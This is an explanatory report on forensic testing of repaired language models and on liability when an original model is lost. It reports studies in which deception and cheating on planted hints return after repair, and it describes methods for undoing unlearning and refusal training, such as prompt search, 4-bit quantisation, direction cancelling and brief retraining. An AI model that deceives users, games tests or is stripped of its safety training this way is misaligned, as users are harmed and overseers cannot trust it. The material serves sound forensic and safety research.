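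A computer can also search for text that brings an answer back when placed at the start of a prompt. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes a search that used six questions about hazardous biology. With the text it found, a model unlearned with RMU answered 53.9% of a large set of such questions correctly, up from 29.9%. The original model scored 64.4%, and guessing would give 25%.

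If adding one short opening text makes the model answer hundreds of factual questions correctly again, that is good evidence that the knowledge survived, because the text is too short to contain the answers. Bringing back harmful advice this way is weaker evidence that the behaviour survived, because people can trick many ordinary models into giving such advice. The examiner should therefore try the same text on a similar model that had no part in the incident.

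### Lowering the precision

Storing a model's weights at lower precision can accidentally undo unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested six unlearning methods on models trained on the Harry Potter novels or BBC news articles. With methods that also protected the model's general ability, the unlearned models kept an average of 21% of the knowledge they were meant to lose, and this rose to 83% after conversion to 4 bits. Conversion to 8 bits made little difference.

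The cause is rounding. A simple conversion to $N$ bits rounds each weight to the nearest multiple of a step

$$\Delta=\frac{\max|w|}{2^{N-1}}$$

where $\max|w|$ is the largest weight in the group. If that is 200, the step is 25 at 4 bits and about 1.6 at 8 bits. Suppose unlearning moved every weight by 0.5. If the weights are spread evenly, only about 2% of them would round to a different 4-bit value, but about 32% would round to a different 8-bit value. The 4-bit version of the unlearned model is therefore almost the same as the 4-bit version of the original. Developers usually unlearn with small changes to avoid damaging the model, which makes this more likely.

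Quantisation is useful to an examiner because it adds no new information to the model. Zhang and colleagues also tested a suitable control, a model fine-tuned without the novels. On a scale of 0 to 100 for repeating the novels' text, the control scored 14.3 before quantisation to 4 bits and 13.6 after, while one unlearned model rose from 0.4 to 66.0.

These experiments tested knowledge of texts, not behaviour. Quantisation might also reverse a light corrective fine-tune, since that too changes the weights only slightly, but an examiner would first have to test this on known repairs. The examiner could also check the precision at which the developer deploys the model, because a developer that repairs a model at 16 bits and deploys it at 4 may unknowingly restore the fault.

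Zhang and colleagues tried to prevent the recovery by making larger changes to selected parts of the model. This mostly worked, but it was sensitive to the settings, and with one method the model's score on a test of factual knowledge fell from 6.7 to zero.

### Looking inside the model

An examiner with the weights can also look for knowledge that a model has but doesn't express. One technique, the logit lens, translates the activity in each layer into the answer the model would give if it stopped there. Another finds a direction in the model's activity that the repair introduced and cancels it while the model runs. If $a$ is a layer's activity and $d$ is that direction, scaled to length one, the layer passes on

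$$a'=a-(a\cdot d)\,d$$

*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* compares these and other tests on Zephyr-7B, an open model, using 1,273 multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. It covers two unlearning methods and ordinary training to refuse such questions. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
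| Ordinary questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Logit lens, best layer | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Opening found by computer search | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Deleting the weights most involved in the suppression | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Cancelling directions | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |
| Training on ten examples without the hazardous knowledge | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Cancelling directions in the model's activations restored all the accuracy that the unlearning method RMU had removed, with no change to the weights. But the logit lens revealed almost no trace of the removed knowledge in the same model, so finding no trace with one tool doesn't show that the knowledge is gone.

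The researchers found the directions by comparing the unlearned model with the original, which an examiner may not have. They also developed a version of the method that doesn't need the original. The repaired model could stand in for the original after a little further training has removed the protection.

Investigators who try to bring back removed conduct by changing a model's internal activity can create the behaviour they are looking for. OpenAI's researchers made a normal GPT-4o misbehave by strengthening its "toxic persona" pattern. Reading the activity without changing it avoids this problem but gives weaker evidence. Tang and Khanna found that their repaired models still detected the pressure to deceive, and that a shift in the later layers seemed to counteract it. That suggests the repair was shallow, but an honest model also needs to detect pressure in order to resist it.

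### Brief further training

A relearning test briefly trains a copy of the repaired model and checks whether the removed behaviour returns unusually fast. Several studies in 2024 showed that a little training can be enough to bring it back.

In the Zephyr experiments, ten examples from texts on subjects that developers had wanted the model to remember, such as general biology, recovered most of the lost accuracy, and a thousand recovered all of it. Refusal training was about as easy to undo as unlearning.

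In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) largely restored unlearned knowledge by training a model on general public information about related subjects, which they called benign relearning. They first removed hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from the language model Zephyr, and checked that the relearning text contained no direct answers to the test questions. An AI judge scored the answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92, the version unlearned with negative preference optimisation (NPO) scored 1, and after relearning it scored 5.08.

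Researchers used unlearning to remove knowledge of the Harry Potter books from a model, then retrained it on passages that never mentioned Hermione Granger. When the unlearning had been shallow, the model produced her name again in more than 70% of tests. Her name was harder to recover after deeper unlearning.

A smaller experiment suggests why training on related text can bring back removed behaviour. Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of names in which "Mark" often followed "Anthony", then used unlearning to remove them. Retraining on lists that stopped at "Anthony" also brought back "Mark". The pair returned in every test after 17 training steps if it had appeared seven times in each original list, but never if it had appeared only once. Unlearning had made both names unlikely without removing the association between them.

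*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) argues that retraining a model on text that shares the removed material's sentence structure does more to bring the material back than retraining on text that shares its subject. If text on the same subject has no effect, an examiner should therefore try text with a more similar sentence structure.

### Revealing a behaviour or teaching it

If an examiner trains a model on harmful answers and the model then gives harmful answers, the training may have taught it the behaviour rather than restored it. To tell which happened from the number of training steps, the examiner needs to know how many steps a model that never had the behaviour would take to learn it.

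Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided the problem by training on some facts and testing others. They chose facts that don't help anyone guess each other, such as the years of unrelated historical events. After Llama 3 8B had unlearned 785 of them, they retrained it on 628 and tested it on the other 157. They measured

$$\text{recovery rate}=\frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

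with both accuracies taken on the facts left out of retraining. For knowledge from the model's original training, the rate was at least 88% with all three unlearning methods.

The researchers also checked that retraining a model on some facts didn't itself teach it the others. They made up a list of people with random birth years. A model that had never seen the list was trained on most of it and got at most 31.2% of the remaining birth years right, little better than guessing.

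When Deeb and Roger taught a model these birth years by fine-tuning and then removed them, two of the three unlearning methods kept the recovery rate below 35%. They tested this on only one dataset, but it suggests that in an incident, a fault that a developer introduced in a late update may be easier to remove permanently than one from pretraining.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* provides a more direct control. The researchers trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both languages, until the two behaved almost identically. When they trained both models on Korean for 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model learned Korean much faster. A model with random starting weights, trained to copy the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one. The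 pattern was the same for multiplication and division.

Two models can pass the same behavioural tests and still differ in what they retain from earlier training. The difference shows only when both get the same further training, so a relearning test needs a comparable model that never had the behaviour as a control.

### Ten steps against 400

Suppose a chatbot told users to stop taking prescribed medicine. The developer repaired it and lost the faulty version, but still has a checkpoint from before the update that introduced the fault. The examiner confirms that the checkpoint doesn't give such advice, then trains copies of the repaired model and the checkpoint on the same small set of bad examples, in the same order and with the same settings. Every few steps, both copies answer a fixed set of new questions. The examiner decides before training that the behaviour has returned in a copy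 when 30% of its answers are harmful.

| Repaired model | Control | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 400 steps | The repaired model probably kept much of the behaviour |
| 10 steps | 10 steps | The training teaches the behaviour quickly, so the test reveals little |
| 400 steps | 400 steps | There is no sign that the repaired model kept it |
| 400 steps | 10 steps | The repair made the behaviour harder to learn, so the test reveals little about the original |

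One training run each for the repaired model and the control isn't enough, because chance affects training. If the examiner trains each model five times and all five repaired copies relearn the behaviour faster than all five controls, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 252. That makes luck in the training runs an unlikely explanation, but the two models may still differ for a reason other than the removed behaviour.

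The behaviour may return quickly because the repair included many conversations about medicine, which prepared the model to learn more about the subject. The examiner can check this by giving the control model the same repair before the test. If the control then also needs only 10 steps, the fast return came from the repair data.

*Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) found that a model's latent knowledge of a fact strongly affects how fast it learns that fact in fine-tuning, and that this differs from model to model. A different company's chatbot is therefore a poor control. If the fault dates from pretraining, even the developer's own earlier checkpoints may contain it, so a good control may not exist.

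The examiner should also repeat the comparison at several learning rates, since a badly chosen rate can hide a difference. The computing cost is modest for a small model. In one study, training a model with 6.9 billion weights for about 10,000 steps took 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which would cost roughly $100 at $3 an hour per chip.

A clear gap between 10 and 400 steps is evidence that an earlier version had the tendency, but it doesn't show how often that version acted on the tendency or what it told a particular user.

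### From knowledge to conduct

Most of this evidence concerns facts. Testing for a removed behaviour is harder because examples of one kind of misconduct can teach a model another. Learning some people's birth years doesn't help a model guess anyone else's, but training GPT-4o on insecure code made it give dangerous medical advice too. An examiner therefore can't safely adapt Deeb and Roger's method by training a model on one kind of misconduct and testing for another, because a model that had never misbehaved might learn the second kind from that training.

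Tang and Khanna come closest to a proper control for deception. Their best repair cut the rate at which two models deceived users from 66.6% and 50.4% to 1.0% and 2.5%. They then trained the repaired models for ten steps on deceptive answers from the removal data. Automatic checks flagged deception in 59.3% and 78.6% of answers to new questions, which is close to the original rate for the first model and above it for the second.

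For comparison, Tang and Khanna trained the original models on ten deceptive examples and counted only the questions those models had previously answered honestly. After training, one model deceived on 44% of these questions and the other on 31%. Tang and Khanna conclude that deception returned far more readily than it could be taught. The gap is real but much smaller than 10 steps against 400, and the comparison is imperfect. The original models already deceived users on other questions, which may have made them quick to learn, but the questions they had answered honestly may have been the hardest to change. A model that had never deceived users would be a better control.

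Training on harmless text avoids much of this problem because the text contains no misconduct to learn. But it may not revive the behaviour. In the same study, 100 steps of training on honest answers left deception near its repaired level. Ordinary fine-tuning can also generally weaken a model's safety training, so this test needs a control too.

In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied two other kinds of misconduct in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model. They taught one copy to cheat on exam questions by following planted hints, and another to misbehave broadly by training it on insecure code. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers then cut cheating from 70.3% to 5.9% and broad misbehaviour from 29.5% to 3.8%. Cheating rose to 11.1% after training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples, and to 35.5% after 2,000 examples of cheating. Broad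 misbehaviour barely changed after the reasoning examples, and even 18,000 examples of insecure code brought it back only to 14.8%.

These figures mainly compare repair methods, so they don't measure how much of the behaviour's return was new learning. The untouched GPT-OSS-20B already followed the planted hints 26.1% of the time.

| Test | Facts and hazardous knowledge | Conduct |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | Recovered some removed knowledge | Recovered much deception after one repair and little after another |
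| Conversion to 4 bits | Recovered most of it | Not covered by the 2024 experiments |
| Cancelling internal directions | Recovered some or all of it | Can create misconduct in a normal model |
| Training on harmless text | Recovered most of it | Did not revive deception, but nearly doubled cheating after one repair |
| Training on examples of the removed material | Recovered most of it, including items left out of the training | Deception returned in ten steps, and broad misbehaviour only partly after 18,000 examples |
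| Control that never had it | Tested with languages, arithmetic and invented birth years | Only a partial control, for deception |

Apart from the work on GPT-4o, these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion weights, and researchers usually knew exactly what they had removed. An examiner looking at a commercial model after an incident would have neither advantage.

### Repairs that resist recovery

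Some methods make removal last, and the best evidence is for knowledge that a model never learned. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion weights on data from which they had filtered out documents about hazardous biology. The strictest filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text, while earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. On other subjects, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

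Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power, but a developer has to do it before training, so using it after an incident means building a new model. The filtered models could still use hazardous information when someone put it in the prompt.

Filtering training data seems to work less well for removing behaviour than for removing facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that they were not consistently harder to retrain into bad behaviour. They suspect that models learn precise facts from a small number of documents, whereas toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If so, a developer can't remove a chatbot's tendency to flatter or deceive just by leaving certain documents out of its training data.

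A cheaper approach is to damage an unlearned model on purpose and then retrain it to imitate its undamaged self. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* calls this UNDO. It mixes the unlearned weights with random noise:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is the noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. A higher $\alpha$ makes the removal more durable but requires more retraining. In the tests with small models, the strongest setting resisted relearning as well as filtering did, while using 60% to 80% of the computing power.

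Work from 2026 has made other repairs more durable:

| Method | What it resisted | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), which changes whole weight matrices in a coordinated way | With NPO, relearned about as slowly as a model trained without the data | The relearning used only a tenth of the removed data |
| MCU, from *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) | Narrowed the recovery of hazardous biology, cybersecurity and dates | Reduced recovery, but did not eliminate it |
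| Simulating relearning during the repair, tested by Tang and Khanna | After ten deceptive examples, only 4.0% and 10.7% of answers were flagged | Ten times the computing power per step. It failed on one model after 25 examples, and both models followed system prompts less reliably |
| PEARL, from He and colleagues | Broad misbehaviour stayed under 2% after 18,000 examples of insecure code | Cheating still returned to 21.8% after 2,000 examples. On a smaller model, ordinary fine-tuning lasted better |

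PEARL starts some of its training partway through bad answers and rewards the model for recovering. This requires a collection of bad answers from the original model. If a developer used a method like this, investigators should ask for that collection, because it may contain many examples of the lost behaviour.

A durable repair isn't a sign of concealment either. A developer has good reason to stop customers from undoing a safety fix, especially if it publishes the weights. But such repairs make it hard to interpret a removed behaviour's slow return. Training on insecure code originally made GPT-OSS-20B misbehave in 29.5% of answers, yet after PEARL the same kind of training had almost no effect. The repaired model was harder to corrupt than one that had never misbehaved. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) presents a method intended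 to stop models from learning abilities they never had. An examiner who can't revive a behaviour therefore needs to know how the developer repaired the model before treating the failure as evidence that the original model didn't misbehave.

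## Reaching a finding when the original model is missing

If nobody can find the original model and attempts to revive the behaviour have failed, an investigator still has to decide what probably happened. Investigators can easily give too much weight to tests of the remaining model.

### What clean runs show

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply once in every 1,000 runs of the same conversation. The chance that $n$ runs will all be clean is

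$$(1-0.001)^n$$

If the reply occurs once in 1,000 runs on average, an expert who reruns the conversation 300 times has a 74% chance of never seeing it, and so learns very little from seeing nothing wrong. The expert would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the reply at least once, or about 30,000 if it occurs only once in 10,000 runs.

Usually nobody knows the true rate, so the expert has to work backwards from the clean runs. They can calculate the highest rate $p$ at which $n$ clean runs would still happen 5% of the time:

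$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If 300 runs produce no harmful replies, the rule of three lets the expert be 95% confident that the rate of such replies is below about 1%. A service with 100,000 similar conversations a month could still be giving up to about 1,000 harmful replies each month. The rule assumes that the runs are independent. If the expert uses the same random seed every time, on software that repeats its output exactly, all 300 runs will give the same reply and count as only one.

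The rule gives a limit only for the system the expert tested. If the developer claims that a user forged the transcript, and the system hasn't changed since the date on it, 3,000 runs without the disputed reply give the claim some support. A model that gives the reply once in 1,000 runs on average would produce 3,000 clean runs only about 5% of the time, while a model that never gives it always would. But the runs could also be clean because the model gives the reply even more rarely than once in 1,000 runs.

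If the developer has since fine-tuned the fault away, clean runs are equally likely whether the transcript is genuine or forged. However many there are, they show only that the repair works. Before counting runs, the expert therefore needs to use deployment records, hashes or previously saved answers to check whether the system has changed.

### What can stand in for the model

| Evidence | How much it can prove | How it can mislead |
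|---|---|---|
| Incident transcript | Strong evidence of what the model wrote, if an independent record supports it | Users can edit a transcript, and one conversation doesn't show how often the fault occurred |
| Server logs | Strong evidence of how often it occurred, if the surviving part is typical | The missing part may be the part that matters |
| Earlier test results | Moderate evidence of how the model usually behaved | The developer chose the prompts and may have tested another version |
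| Other customers' records | Moderate evidence, and stronger if unconnected people saved similar replies | Their system prompts and filters may differ, and people tend to save striking replies |
| Sibling checkpoint (another saved version from the same line of training) | Moderate evidence, and stronger the closer it is to the lost version | The fault may have appeared or disappeared between the two |
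| Copy at a cloud host | As good as the original weights, if its hash matches an earlier record | The host may use different prompts, filters or precision |
| Internal messages about the change | Often the best evidence of why the developer made it | Engineers may have guessed wrongly about what caused the fault |

If only part of the log survives, the expert has to find out why the rest is missing. Suppose a service had 20,000 relevant conversations, half of them survive, and eight of those contain the harmful reply. If chance alone decided which ones survived, the overall rate was probably about 0.08%. If the expert knows nothing about how the others disappeared, the rate could be anywhere from 0.04% to just over 50%. An automatic rule that deletes everything after 30 days is unlikely to remove harmful replies more often than others, but users who delete their own chats may well do so because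 of what the chats contain.

Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 case in which the EU's highest court held that pacemakers and implanted defibrillators from a group with a much higher failure rate than normal could count as defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. Someone with a sibling checkpoint could make a similar argument, but it would be weaker because further training may have changed the behaviour in dispute, whereas pacemakers of one type share a design. The expert should therefore find out how the sibling's training differed from the lost model's.

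### How EU law shifts the burden

Even with good substitutes, an injured person may be unable to prove that the lost model was defective. The outcome may then depend on who has the burden of proof. The EU's new product liability rules can shift part of that burden without proof of intent, unlike the US federal rule on adverse inferences for lost electronic information.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products, expressly including software, even if they took reasonable care. People can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. According to Wolf Theiss' *EU Product Liability Directive Tracker 2026* (2026), the directive became the EU's main no-fault regime for harm from AI after the EU withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

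A claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order disclosure. The defendant must then hand over relevant evidence "at the defendant's disposal", but only what is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who sees them.

The claimant still has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But the court must presume that the product was defective if any of these applies:

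- the defendant fails to disclose the relevant evidence;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use or in ordinary circumstances.

If the claimant has established a defect and the damage is of a kind typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

Another presumption applies when, even after disclosure, the claimant faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the case, in particular because of technical or scientific complexity. The claimant then only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the court must presume it. The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions with its own evidence.

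The directive doesn't require a company to keep evidence before a claim. A developer that has deleted a checkpoint could argue that the file is no longer at its disposal, so it hasn't failed to disclose anything. The claimant could answer that the model's deletion has created excessive difficulties. The words "in particular" suggest that technical complexity is not the only difficulty that counts, but no court has yet decided this.

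### Updates and older products

A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. It can't use this defence if the defect came from software or an update within its control, or from its failure to supply an update needed for safety. Control includes the ability to supply updates. A developer that runs a chatbot on its own servers can change it at any time, so it will struggle to argue that a fault appeared after the chatbot left its control.

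A later update doesn't by itself prove that the earlier version was defective. However, the court must take account of recalls and other safety interventions, and an urgent fine-tune after an injury might count as one. A repair may therefore help a claimant more than it would in a US federal court, where Rule 407 generally bars using repairs to prove a defect.

The directive applies to products that first go on the EU market, or into commercial use there, after 8 December 2026. A May 2026 correction changed the date from 9 December. The 1985 rules still cover earlier products. This will cause arguments about chatbots that developers launched years ago and have updated since. A developer could argue that the 2027 version is still the product it launched in 2023, while a claimant could argue that a new model makes it a new product.

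People generally have ten years from a product's launch to bring a claim, or 25 if an injury was slow to appear. A developer may therefore want an old checkpoint in 2036 to defend itself.

### Which countries are ready

A directive generally gives people no rights against a private company until their country has put it into national law. All 27 member states must do this by 9 December 2026, and some will miss that date. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), written less than four months before the deadline, listed only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. It found no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

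Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. On 4 December, Januschewsky (2026) noted in *Neue Produkthaftung* that Austria still had only a ministry draft. Wolf Theiss reports that Bulgaria's draft had not reached parliament by 27 November, but the government intends the new rules to apply retroactively if parliament adopts them late.

National laws may also differ. The Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties", which could make that presumption easier to obtain. Reed Smith questions whether the directive allows the looser wording. It also warns that companies could have to disclose communications with their in-house lawyers, which many EU countries don't treat as privileged. In New York, OpenAI claimed privilege over its reasons for deleting two datasets of pirated books, but a developer in some EU countries might be unable to withhold in-house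 legal advice about deleting a model.

In its *Stellungnahme Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), DIHK, which represents Germany's chambers of industry and commerce, argues that the disclosure rules contradict basic principles of German civil procedure and will force companies to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves from speculative demands for evidence. This is a real burden, but a careful AI developer should be keeping much of that documentation anyway.

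### Malfunction as evidence in the US

Under the malfunction doctrine in American product liability law, many states let a jury infer a defect from the malfunction itself when nobody can examine the product. For example, if a new television catches fire and burns to ash, the owner can't show which part failed, but the jury can still infer a defect because new televisions don't normally catch fire unless something is wrong with them.

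In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan proposes a similar rule for negligence claims involving foundation models, the general-purpose models behind chatbots and agents. Plaintiffs in negligence claims normally have to show what the developer did carelessly. Under the proposed rule, a plaintiff who proved that a model had clearly malfunctioned could take the case to a jury without expert evidence of carelessness. The jury could find for the plaintiff, but wouldn't have to.

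Ramakrishnan offers two possible definitions of a malfunction. Under the first, a model malfunctions if it acts much as a person would and its conduct would be a serious crime or intentional wrong if a person did it. Under the second, it malfunctions if it violates a clear safety expectation. Encouraging a user to commit suicide would meet both definitions.

One reason for the proposal is that plaintiffs may struggle to find independent experts. Many specialists outside AI companies used to work for them and may still own shares, or depend on them for access to models. A missing checkpoint makes this worse because even a willing expert has less to examine. The plaintiff would still have to prove that the model gave the harmful reply and that the reply caused the injury, so the transcript would become more important.

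One objection is that courts developed the doctrine mainly for manufacturing defects, where one television differs from the others on the production line. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a bad reply is more like a design defect, as Ramakrishnan acknowledges. A rare bad reply may also be weak evidence of negligence, because a developer that tested a model thoroughly could still miss a fault that appears once in ten million conversations, or one that a user worked hard to provoke. Ramakrishnan considers an egregious malfunction powerful but not conclusive evidence of negligence, which seems right for common faults but too strong for very rare ones.

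Ramakrishnan also warns that any liability gives developers a reason not to investigate or disclose harm, and concludes that AI needs regulation in advance as well as lawsuits afterwards. If a plaintiff could reach a jury without the checkpoint, a developer would gain less from deleting it but more from deleting the log that confirms the transcript. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislators allow extra damages when a developer fails to discover and disclose a harmful incident. Legislators could extend this to developers that fail to preserve the model.

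### The blocked vent

Suppose a German company launches a home-repair chatbot in January 2027. On 3 March it tells a tenant in Munich to seal the air vent beside her gas boiler to stop a draught. She does, and is hospitalised with carbon monoxide poisoning. On 5 March she sends the company her saved copy of the conversation and demands compensation. On 8 March the company fine-tunes the model and overwrites the old weights. A month after the incident, the company deletes its record of her conversation under a 30-day deletion rule. It keeps a random tenth of all conversations for quality checks, but hers isn't among them.

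A court-appointed expert starts work in June and runs the tenant's conversation through the repaired model 300 times. Every reply is safe. The expert gives these results no weight as evidence of how the model behaved in March, because the company has changed the model since then.

The expert then checks the tenant's copy against the company's usage records, which show that her account received a 412-token reply at 21:14 on 3 March. The reply in her copy has the same time and length, although she had never seen those records.

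Next, the expert searches the surviving tenth of the log, which includes 400 conversations from before the repair about draughts near boilers. The chatbot advised blocking a vent in six of them, or 1.5% (95% confidence interval about 0.6% to 3.2%). The company chose the tenth at random, so the full log probably contained about 60 such replies. The chatbot gave this advice in none of the 500 similar conversations from after the repair. If the repair had made no difference, the chance of all six replies coming before it would be about 1 in 130.

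Training records show that the model was fine-tuned on 8 March, and most of the 2,000 training examples are about ventilation. The expert considers a relearning test but has no comparable model that never had the fault, so the result would be hard to interpret.

Internal messages show that the product manager received the tenant's letter on 6 March and asked engineers to fix the "vent advice" quickly. Nobody mentioned keeping or deleting the old weights. The company had also overwritten the previous version in all 11 earlier updates.

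| Question | Finding | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot give the tenant this advice? | Yes | Strong. The usage record supports her copy, and other users got similar advice |
| How often did it give such advice? | In roughly 0.6% to 3.2% of conversations about draughts near boilers | Moderate. There are only six examples, and the rate for her exact conversation is unknown |
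| Did the company alter the model? | Yes, on 8 March | Very strong. The training records show it directly |
| Did the alteration remove the behaviour? | Probably | Fairly strong. A new filter on the same day could also explain the change |
| Was the company careless with the evidence? | Yes | Strong. It had the tenant's letter two days before it overwrote the weights |
| Did it overwrite them to hide the fault? | Not proved | Weak. The timing is suspicious, but the company did the same after every update |

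The finding on intent could change if the company had archived all 11 earlier versions but not this one, because the expert would then have good reason to suspect concealment. A message asking an engineer to make sure that nobody could test the old version would be even stronger evidence.

In a US federal court, the tenant would probably not get an adverse inference on these facts, because she couldn't prove that the company intended to deprive her of the weights. In Germany she wouldn't need to prove intent. She could argue that advice to seal a boiler vent was an obvious malfunction and that carbon monoxide poisoning is a typical result of following it. If the court agreed, it would presume the defect and the causal link. The company could try to show that the old model was as safe as people were entitled to expect, but would have to do so without the weights it overwrote.
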